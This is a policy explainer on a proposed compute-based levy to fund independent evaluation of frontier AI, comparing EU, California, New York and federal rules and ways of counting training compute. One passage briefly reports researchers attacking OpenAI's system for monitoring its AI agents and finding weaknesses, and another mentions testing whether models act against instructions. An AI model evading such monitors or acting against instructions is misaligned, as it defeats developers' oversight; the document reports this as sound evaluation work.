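# Charging frontier AI developers by training compute to fund independent evaluation

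## Independent evaluation, who pays for it, and what a compute levy would charge

A compute levy would be a compulsory charge on AI developers, based on how much computation they use to train their models, that pays for people outside the company to test those models. During training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, doing simple arithmetic on enormous amounts of text and other data to produce a working model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that do this at the largest scale. No law in force seems to charge developers by the amount of computation they use in training, but laws in the EU, California and New York already use that amount to decide which models or developers they cover. New York will also bill large developers for its oversight costs.

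### Evaluators and their budgets

An independent evaluation is an examination of a model by people who do not work for its developer. Evaluators want to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it acts against its instructions, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-founded a non-profit to promote the practice, prefers the wider term "frontier AI auditing". In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines it as outsiders verifying developers' claims about safety and security, and judging the companies' systems and practices against standards.

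A single test score is rarely enough to judge what a model can do. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes evaluators who try different software tools with a model until they find the setup in which it performs best. They then read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because it may have reached a right answer by brute force or given a wrong one because the question was badly written.

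METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, published summaries in 2026 of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also tests the companies' defences. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

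Governments also have evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before companies release them. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements with developers and added three in May 2026 (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the models, including their source code. But the office is short of evaluators. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the responsible unit as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

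Taxpayers and donors pay for most of this. DSIT (2025), the UK science ministry that houses the AI Security Institute, set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. That money also covers research and grants, so the testing budget is smaller. CAISI has far less, with IFP putting its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Most of that would go on staff. IFP budgets computing at 8% of personnel and overhead costs, or less than $6 million.

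Donations fund METR. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, more than four times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may take several years to pay. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

Neither government funding nor donations are tied to the amount of testing there is to do. A bill in the US House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, a figure that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes to a procedural ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) called donations unpredictable and too small to support an evaluation industry. METR's fundraising since then weakens the claim that donations are too small, at least for the best-known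 evaluator, but not the claim that they are unpredictable.

### When the developer picks the examiner

An alternative is for each developer to hire its own evaluator. OpenAI proposed something close to this in June 2026, in a blueprint for federal law that would require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and raised the standard objection that the company chooses and pays its own auditor.

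Financial dependence can bias an evaluation without anyone lying. Suppose a small testing firm earns half its income from one AI company. Its staff know that a harsh report could lose them next year's contract. The company can narrow the scope of the test when it draws up the terms, and it can switch to a more agreeable evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing that found a bias towards results that suit management. This evidence all comes from accounting, and they give no case of an AI evaluator softening a finding for a client. Evaluators who depend on their standing among researchers may behave better than Andersen did, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether they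 do, which is much of the reason for wanting evaluators to be independent.

Under a compulsory levy, a developer owes the money whatever the evaluators find, so it cannot punish a bad report by withholding payment. The money goes to a fund, which can choose the evaluator and set the task. The fund's role probably matters more than the guaranteed payment, because a developer that had to pay but could still pick its evaluator would keep most of its leverage.

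In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that government examiners do all the testing at first. If a market of private examiners develops, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. Even with the regulator handling the fees, each developer would still select one of its examiners, and in the last phase the government would assign the other. To limit the remaining conflict of interest, ARI would cap the share of an examiner's income that can come from any one developer and rotate examiners periodically. ARI does not specify how much each developer should pay.

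Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest each company could contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (data centres, chips and other long-lived assets). They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital budgets of $19 billion to $100 billion, and note that large US companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. Two contributions at the top of that range would more than cover IFP's estimate for CAISI.

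The plan relies on companies agreeing to contribute, so one that disliked the assessors' findings could presumably leave. The first money would come from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, since a developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider may have little of it even if its models are large.

Even a compulsory charge would leave evaluators with some ties to the companies. METR takes no company money, but Barnes still listed free model access among its conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Evaluators need that access whoever pays them, so the law would have to guarantee it separately. The companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby over how the charge is designed and how the fund is run. A levy also doesn't settle who should do the testing, since it could pay for either government staff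 or private evaluators. Khan points out that with only about five leading developers, government staff could do the assessments, perhaps sooner and more independently than a private industry that hardly exists yet.

### Levy, base, rate and threshold

A levy here means a compulsory charge on a group of firms that funds a stated purpose. The law needs a separate clause setting out that purpose. Otherwise, Faivre and Cen warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the revenue may go into the general budget and never reach the evaluators. Their three reasons for taxing AI are to pay for oversight, discourage harmful activity, and redistribute AI's costs and gains. They argue that annual government funding can shift with political priorities, while a tax on the sector that creates the need for oversight would provide steady revenue. They cite tobacco as a precedent, where fees on the regulated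 companies help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's work on their products.

The *levy base* is the quantity on which each firm's charge is calculated, and the *rate* is the amount due per unit of it. A *coverage threshold* is the level used to determine whether a firm or model falls under the rule. For example, a hypothetical levy might have revenue as its base, a rate of 0.1% and a coverage threshold of $500 million in revenue. A developer with revenue of $2 billion would pay $2 million, and one with revenue of $400 million would pay nothing.

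People easily confuse the base with the threshold when both use the same unit. For example, ARI's plan covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than a certain amount of computation and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds determine which developers are covered but don't affect how much they pay, and the same is true of the compute thresholds in EU law and US state laws.

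### Charging by the operation

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the US state laws use 10^26, which is ten times as many. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, running without pause, would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. The two thresholds are fairly close together for this industry because training requirements grow quickly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) put their doubling time at six to twelve months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about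 20 to 40 months.

In the simplest compute levy, each developer reports the operations it used in training during the year, multiplies them by a rate and pays the result into a fund that it does not control:

charge = rate × operations

Suppose that developer A used 10^26 operations and the smaller developer B used 2 × 10^26. At a hypothetical rate of $1 million per 10^26 operations, A owes $1 million and B owes $2 million, so B, which paid nothing under the revenue levy, now owes more than A. If these two firms alone had to raise the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI, the rate would be $28 million per 10^26 operations. A would then owe $28 million, or 1.4% of its revenue, and B would owe $56 million, or 14%. A young company that trains a very large model before it has many customers would be in a position like B's.

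As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proposal to charge developers by the FLOP for independent evaluation. Faivre and Cen come closest. They discuss possible bases for a tax to fund oversight, and their examples include "frontier training compute" and high-risk deployments. They give no rate or formula and take no position on which tax governments should prefer. They also warn that size cut-offs based on training compute are brittle, because firms will restructure to stay just below them. That objection applies less to a charge that rises smoothly from the first operation, because there is no cut-off to stay below, but such a charge gives developers a reason to underreport compute at every scale.

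A tax on operations, or FLOP tax, has also been discussed as a way to replace the tax revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, treat it as one of the most serious alternatives to the tax they favour, which is on tokens, the chunks of text by which companies bill for the use of a model. They concede that operations may be easier to audit than tokens. Their main objection is that operations are an unstable measure of what AI does in the economy. If a company produces the same output with half the operations, its tax halves while its effect on workers stays the same. They are discussing a tax on running models to replace lost revenue, not a charge on training to fund testing, but an evaluation fund could also lose income if developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

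Before anyone could send out a bill for a compute levy, four things would have to be in place:

1. A counting rule, which says which operations belong in a model's training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a narrow definition would let developers leave out work that was integral to making the model.
2. A figure that the developer can measure and that someone else can check.
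3. A reason to charge by operations instead of by revenue or by the number of models. Larger training runs might make more work for evaluators, or produce riskier models, or simply show which companies can afford to pay.
4. A formula that turns operations into money, and that says who pays nothing and what happens when the fund collects too much or too little.

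## How current laws use compute: to decide who is covered

Existing laws have not needed a formula of this kind because a regulator applying a coverage threshold only has to know whether a model is above it. Calculating a levy also requires knowing how far above the threshold the model is.

This matters most when the figures are uncertain. Suppose a regulator estimates that a developer used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model, but the true figure could be anywhere from half to double that. The model is over the 10^26 threshold in US state law either way. But at the CAISI example's hypothetical rate of $28 million per 10^26 operations, the developer could owe anywhere from $70 million to $280 million.

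The compute thresholds in force also differ from a levy on total operations because they apply to one model at a time. A developer that trained ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each would stay outside the US state laws, despite using nine times the threshold amount in total, but it would pay the levy on all ten.

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds.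 It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If it succeeds, the extra duties don't apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people use it. A provider can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the designation.

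The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and is supposed to do so when better algorithms or chips make it outdated. Experts writing for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, have advised raising it to 10^26. As of December 2026, it still appears to be 10^25.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations would exempt many models. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed each threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. It projected that about ten would be above 10^26 by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45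 and 148 above 10^26. A fund charging a fixed fee per model could not plan its income from ranges this wide.

The number of companies is much smaller, since the leading developers have several large models each. Khan's figure of about five leading developers is a rough guide to how few firms would pay most of a levy, though more than five have probably crossed the lower EU threshold.

The Act does not provide for billing these companies for the AI Office's work. The only amount it ties to a provider's size is the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider's compute can bring it under the rules but does not affect the maximum fine.

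### California: a fee that disappeared and a revenue test

California's legislature first tried to regulate the largest models with SB 1047, a 2024 bill. Early drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology and let it charge fees, including one for each compliance certificate a developer submitted. The fees had to cover, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of administering the division's part of the law. The drafts had no formula for setting the fees and did not tie them to compute. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

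SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no such fee. It covers frontier developers, firms that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

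Under the revenue test, a company that uses more compute can have lighter duties than one that uses less. Developer B, from the earlier example, used twice as many operations as developer A but would have the lighter duties because its revenue was only $400 million. Developer A, with revenue of $2 billion, would have the heavier duties once its model exceeded 10^26 operations.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. SB 53 directs it to prefer simple definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a compute threshold before training because they plan large runs in advance. But compute is harder for outsiders to verify than revenue, which listed companies already publish in audited accounts.

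### New York's shares without a measure

New York first tried to cover developers based on their compute spending, then adopted the same two tests. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with what JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* calls "per-model and aggregate training spend thresholds". The main ones were $100 million in compute costs for a single model and $100 million in total for a developer's frontier models.

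Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace its compute-cost tests with a revenue test (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). In her accompanying memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) reports that the thresholds are now the same as California's, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (Morrison Foerster) finds that the two states require identical risk frameworks and transparency reports.

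From 1 January 2027, New York will also charge large frontier developers for the operating expenses of administering the Act, including all direct and indirect costs. Under section 1428(4) of the General Business Law, developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares", and the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator for banks and insurers, will bill them. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. If it pays late, the new DFS office responsible for the Act can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

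Section 1428 requires pro rata shares but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. Shares by revenue, by number of frontier models or by operations would all fit the wording, and equal shares arguably would too. New York law is more specific for some other industries. Insurers share the department's costs of regulating them in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, while the head of the department sets the proportions for banks and must find them just and reasonable. The RAISE Act doesn't expressly leave the choice to the department, but section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, lets the new office make rules to implement the Act, and the office could presumably use that power to set the shares.

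As of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have said publicly how it will calculate the assessments. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 10 November the office opened a registration portal, which large developers must use by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that these developers will have to pay assessments but gives no method for calculating them. Unless the department has told them privately, companies are registering without knowing how their charges will be set.

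The department's rule for virtual-currency firms gives some idea of what it might do. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* describes an annual bill in two parts:

annual bill = supervisory component + regulatory component

The supervisory component reflects the extra work of regulating larger and more complex firms. The department sorts licensees into small, medium and large, using size as a stand-in for complexity. CryptoSlate identifies two measures of size: the dollar value of the virtual currency a firm holds for customers, and the number of its New York transactions in the previous year. For the regulatory component, the department divides the operating costs that the supervisory component doesn't cover equally among all licensees.

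If the department copied this for AI, it could sort developers into bands by compute, revenue or number of models, and divide the rest of the cost equally. Bands would also make errors in the figures less important, because a developer's supervisory charge would depend on its band and not on its exact number of operations. A developer near the edge of a band would still have reason to dispute the count. But it might matter that there are more virtual-currency firms than AI developers, and that the transactions the department counts are part of the business it supervises. Because there are only a handful of large AI developers, the department may decide that equal shares are good enough.

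However DIGIT divides the bill among developers, the money is for administering the Act. DIGIT will register developers, receive incident reports and risk summaries, write rules and, from 2028, publish an annual report. None of these duties requires it to test a model. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they make those arrangements themselves. The levy therefore funds oversight, and it could pay for independent evaluation only on a generous reading of "administering".

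On the day the portal opened, Hochul also announced a separate centre in New York that will independently test frontier systems, carry out research and train safety experts, as Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. Section 1428 does not provide for such a centre, so the legislature would probably have to widen the purpose of the assessment if the state wanted AI developers to fund it.

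### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create three tiers of developer. The lowest tier is defined by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and on AI-related development spending, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. Each tier's duties add to those of the tier below.

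| Tier | Further tests | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment, with reports at least every six months |

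AI development spending is the closest of these tests to compute. It includes what a company pays to train its models, which would cover renting chips, but also what it spends on other development work, security and evaluation. A company like developer B, whose revenue is too low for the heavier duties in California and New York, would be a large developer under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. But it could not reach the top tier on spending alone, because of the separate revenue test.

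The registration fee has a narrower purpose than New York's assessment. The federal official in charge would have to collect enough from large and very large developers to offset the cost of running the registration system, and the bill has no formula for dividing that cost. Each developer would hire and pay its own examiners for the audits and continuing assessments, which are more expensive, instead of using a shared fund. The bill bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result, and verification organisations would need a licence and proof that they are independent of the industry. But a very large developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

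The official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models with fewer operations, only Congress could lower the compute threshold to cover those developers. The EU Act, by contrast, lets the Commission amend its threshold in either direction.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It seems to have made no reported progress since. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

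If the bill did pass, it could undo New York's charge. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws the bill is meant to displace. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't mention assessments like New York's, but the charge under section 1428 only recovers the cost of administering the RAISE Act. If most of that Act's duties were displaced, New York would have little cost left to recover.

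### Ranking developers by size

In both state laws and the federal bill, compute determines whether a developer is covered and money determines how much it has to do. The federal sponsors justified their tiers as a way to spare smaller companies. Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", and Obernolte wanted oversight to focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models. New York's legislators wrote in the findings of S. 8828 that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A revenue test fits that aim poorly, because it would give B fewer duties than A even if B's larger model were more dangerous.

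These are reasons for giving smaller companies less paperwork. They don't establish who causes more work for evaluators or how to divide a levy, so the choice of revenue is only weak evidence against charging by compute. It does show that legislators were comfortable using revenue to rank companies by size. New York's experience is slightly stronger evidence, because its legislature passed a bill that ranked companies by compute spending and then gave up that measure. But the governor objected to vague drafting, and the replacement also had the advantage of matching California.

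Of these bills, SB 1047 came closest to charging by the amount of compute, through a penalty clause. Under its final version, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training cost, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill defined that cost as the price of the computing power used, at average cloud prices at the time of training. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the first penalty could have reached $20 million.

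Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection would apply to a levy that charged developers by compute on the grounds that bigger models are riskier.

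## What counts as training compute

The size of a charge based on training compute depends on which operations are counted. Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. They then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. They may also use other models to write training material, teach the new model to imitate a larger one, run experiments that fail, and test the result. Counting rules differ on how much of this work to include.

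### Four rules and one model

The most detailed rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to estimate cumulative training compute. In general, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude, and warns that the list may change. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

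California and New York each define what counts as training compute in one sentence, and the wording is nearly identical. California's is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the statute, and New York's is in the Assembly version of its amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

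The industry's rule comes from the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It excludes compute used to train abandoned versions of a model and any other models that developers trained separately.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper and his co-authors, proposes a much broader count that includes work upstream of the finished model, so that a developer can't shrink its total by moving work to an earlier stage.

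The table applies these rules to an invented model, in units of 10^26 operations. The pre-training figure excludes recomputed steps, which have their own row, and the last column uses the broadest version of the upstream approach.

| Work | Amount | EU guidelines | State laws | Frontier Model Forum | Upstream rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later training | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
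| Private synthetic data | 0.3 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Training the parent model | 5.0 | No | Not mentioned | No, by implication | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Recomputation | 0.4 | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Evaluation | 0.1 | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| **Total** | | **2.9** | **2.6** | **2.6** | **9.8** |

The EU total is the most certain because the Commission explicitly addresses every row. The state total includes only the items the laws name, but legislators wrote that the count "shall include" those items, which doesn't rule out others. A regulator could argue, for example, that recomputed steps are part of the original training run, and that would raise the total to 3.0. The Forum's total would be 2.9 if it included synthetic data. Without recomputation, the upstream total would fall to 9.4.

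### Work done by other models

The parent model accounts for more than half of the upstream total. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs of a larger parent. This can take much less compute than training the student to the same standard from scratch. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities using 3% of the parent's training compute.

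The Commission tells providers not to count the parent's training, but its guidelines don't explain why. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), outside experts who advised the Commission, argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for leaving out the training of helper models in general, on the grounds that nobody can reliably say how much of a helper's training compute ends up as capability in the model it helps. They would count only the operations a fixed parent performs while teaching. The objection is that the student then looks much less capable than it is, because the count omits most of the compute used to produce it.

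The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the 2026 amendments removed that clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, the clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly used distillation to train models. An unnamed source in the article complained that removing the clause had "let China off the hook".

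A levy can handle the parent differently because it charges developers rather than individual models. If the same company trained both models, it can be billed for the parent's 5.0 units once, under the parent's count. Adding them to the student's count as well would charge the company twice. If the parent belongs to a competitor, the upstream rule would make the student's developer pay for operations it never performed, based on a figure the competitor may keep secret.

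The levy must still charge someone for training the parent model. California and New York cover a developer once it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases that model. The EU AI Act applies to models that a provider places on the market. The Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, but a company might still argue that the Act doesn't cover a parent model used only to teach other models. A levy that copied the EU's scope could therefore miss the largest training run.

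Synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, is harder to classify. The Commission counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discards some of it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the operations used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data, since developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public material.

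Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. They compare such data to text written by people, which adds nothing to the count until a model trains on it. They also point out that auditors would struggle to identify synthetic text in a dataset, and that a developer making its own data shouldn't be worse off than one buying it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's introductory explanation, lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

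Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4 it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, although it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Under a levy, the Commission's distinction would also make developers pay to keep synthetic data private. At the hypothetical rate of $28 million per 10^26 operations, the invented model's developer could save $8.4 million by publishing its synthetic data, but it might prefer to pay rather than give the data to competitors.

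In some methods, generating the data takes far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training operations would miss more than 99% of the total. They would include both, because the moves depended on the system's abilities at that point in training and would have been much less useful for training another model.

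The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that developers can use a lot of compute on reward models and that the quality of the scores affects what the main model learns. As developers rely more on reward models, distillation and machine-made practice environments, more of the work that produces a model's capabilities falls outside some of these rules.

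### Experiments, repeated steps and tests

Failed experiments account for 1.5 units in the example. The Commission leaves them out if they improved the model only through what the staff learned from them. The Forum gives a similar reason for leaving them out: the finished model doesn't explicitly include information from abandoned branches. Erben and colleagues compare these experiments to earlier research, which also helps developers build better models but isn't counted toward any one model's training compute.

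The case for counting failed experiments is that the developer might not have found the successful method without them. Excluding them also leaves a boundary that is easy to move. The compute used to generate a hundred synthetic samples counts in full even if the developer discards ninety, but an experiment in making synthetic data doesn't count if it fails and the developer discards the results. Developers would therefore have a reason to label as much discarded work as possible "experiments". Charging for all experiments would remove that incentive, but it would also tax research, including research on making models safer.

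Recomputation is less contentious. During training, chips hold many intermediate results in memory for later use. To save memory, developers often delete some of these results and calculate them again when needed. The Forum excludes the second calculation because it does nothing for the model's capabilities. If two developers trained identical models, counting recomputation would charge more to the one whose chips had less memory. The argument for counting it is that the chips did perform those operations, and excluding them requires the developer to estimate and subtract them.

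The Commission excludes evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as long as the work is purely diagnostic. This suits a levy meant to pay for testing, because charging for evaluation would discourage companies from doing their own. Including the invented model's 0.1 units of evaluation would cost its developer $2.8 million. Casper and his co-authors also want to avoid discouraging efforts to reduce risk, so the upstream column leaves evaluation out.

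The exemption would also need a limit. If a developer trained a model on transcripts of successful attacks, the work that produced them would no longer be purely diagnostic. Erben and colleagues advise against extending the exemption to safety training. They argue that it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities, and that some safety techniques improve both safety and capabilities.

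### From a threshold to a bill

The invented model is over both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds under every rule in the table. The EU and state counts are close enough that they would disagree only about a model near a threshold. The upstream count is more than three times as large as either, so it would bring in more models, but only those whose EU or state count is within about a factor of four of a threshold.

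A levy of $28 million per 10^26 operations would cost the developer about $73 million under the state wording, $81 million under the EU guidelines and $274 million under the upstream rule.

If the levy had to raise a fixed amount, a broader count would allow a lower rate. Developers with different training methods would still end up with different shares. Suppose the invented model belongs to developer C, and developer D trained one model from scratch with 5.2 units and had nothing else to count. They have to raise the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI:

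| Counting rule | C's units | D's units | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State wording | 2.6 | 5.2 | $28 million | $56 million |
| EU guidelines | 2.9 | 5.2 | $30 million | $54 million |
| Upstream | 9.8 | 5.2 | $55 million | $29 million |

C would lobby for the state wording and D for the upstream rule. If both developers used every kind of work in the same proportions, the choice of rule would not change their shares, and neither would gain by lobbying.

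Small exemptions matter more for the same reason. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor operations out of their detailed accounts if these total less than 20% of training compute, which they consider reasonable because compute thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. But leaving out 20% would take about $16 million off an $81 million bill, and the Commission allows an even larger error of 30% in developers' estimates.

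The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, whatever its precision (the number of bits a chip uses for each number). Erben and colleagues explain that precision has little effect on a model's capabilities if the number of operations is the same. But this could also be a problem for a levy, because halving the precision typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations a second. If two developers rented the same chips for the same time, the one using half the precision could owe twice as much.

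### One base model, several products

Developers often train one large base model and adapt it into several products. Suppose a base model took 2.0 units of compute to train and its developer used another 0.4 on each of three products: a conversational model, a coding model and a scientific research model.

The Commission would treat all of this as one model. Under its guidelines, a model starts with the large pre-training run and includes anything the provider does to it afterwards. The total is 3.2 units, or about $90 million at the hypothetical rate.

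The Forum would have the developer report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. It reasons that assessing every version would be extremely expensive and reveal little more. Under this rule, the total would be 2.4 units, or $67 million. The rule may be sensible for finding out how capable the company's models are, but a levy based on it would ignore 0.8 units, or two-thirds of the later training. A regulator could also read the state laws as treating each product as a separate model that includes the original run. Adding up the three products would then count the original run three times, for a total of 7.2 units, or $202 million.

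A levy could avoid both problems by charging for each operation once, when the developer performs it. The developer would pay for the base model in the year it was trained, and each product would add only its own 0.4 units. The law would still need a rule for which kinds of work to charge for, but not one for how many models the developer had made.

Combining models causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and builds them into one larger model. The Commission would count the training of all ten, or 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest, or 10^25, because the combined model isn't necessarily ten times as capable. They admit that this could let developers hide operations. If the developer had already paid the levy on each of the ten models, it would owe only for the compute used to combine them.

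### Models that keep changing

Some developers update a model repeatedly without giving it a new name. Under the Commission's broad definition, the compute for all updates by the same provider counts toward one total, before or after release, until the provider starts a new large pre-training run. Recital 111 refers only to work before deployment, but the Commission tells providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life.

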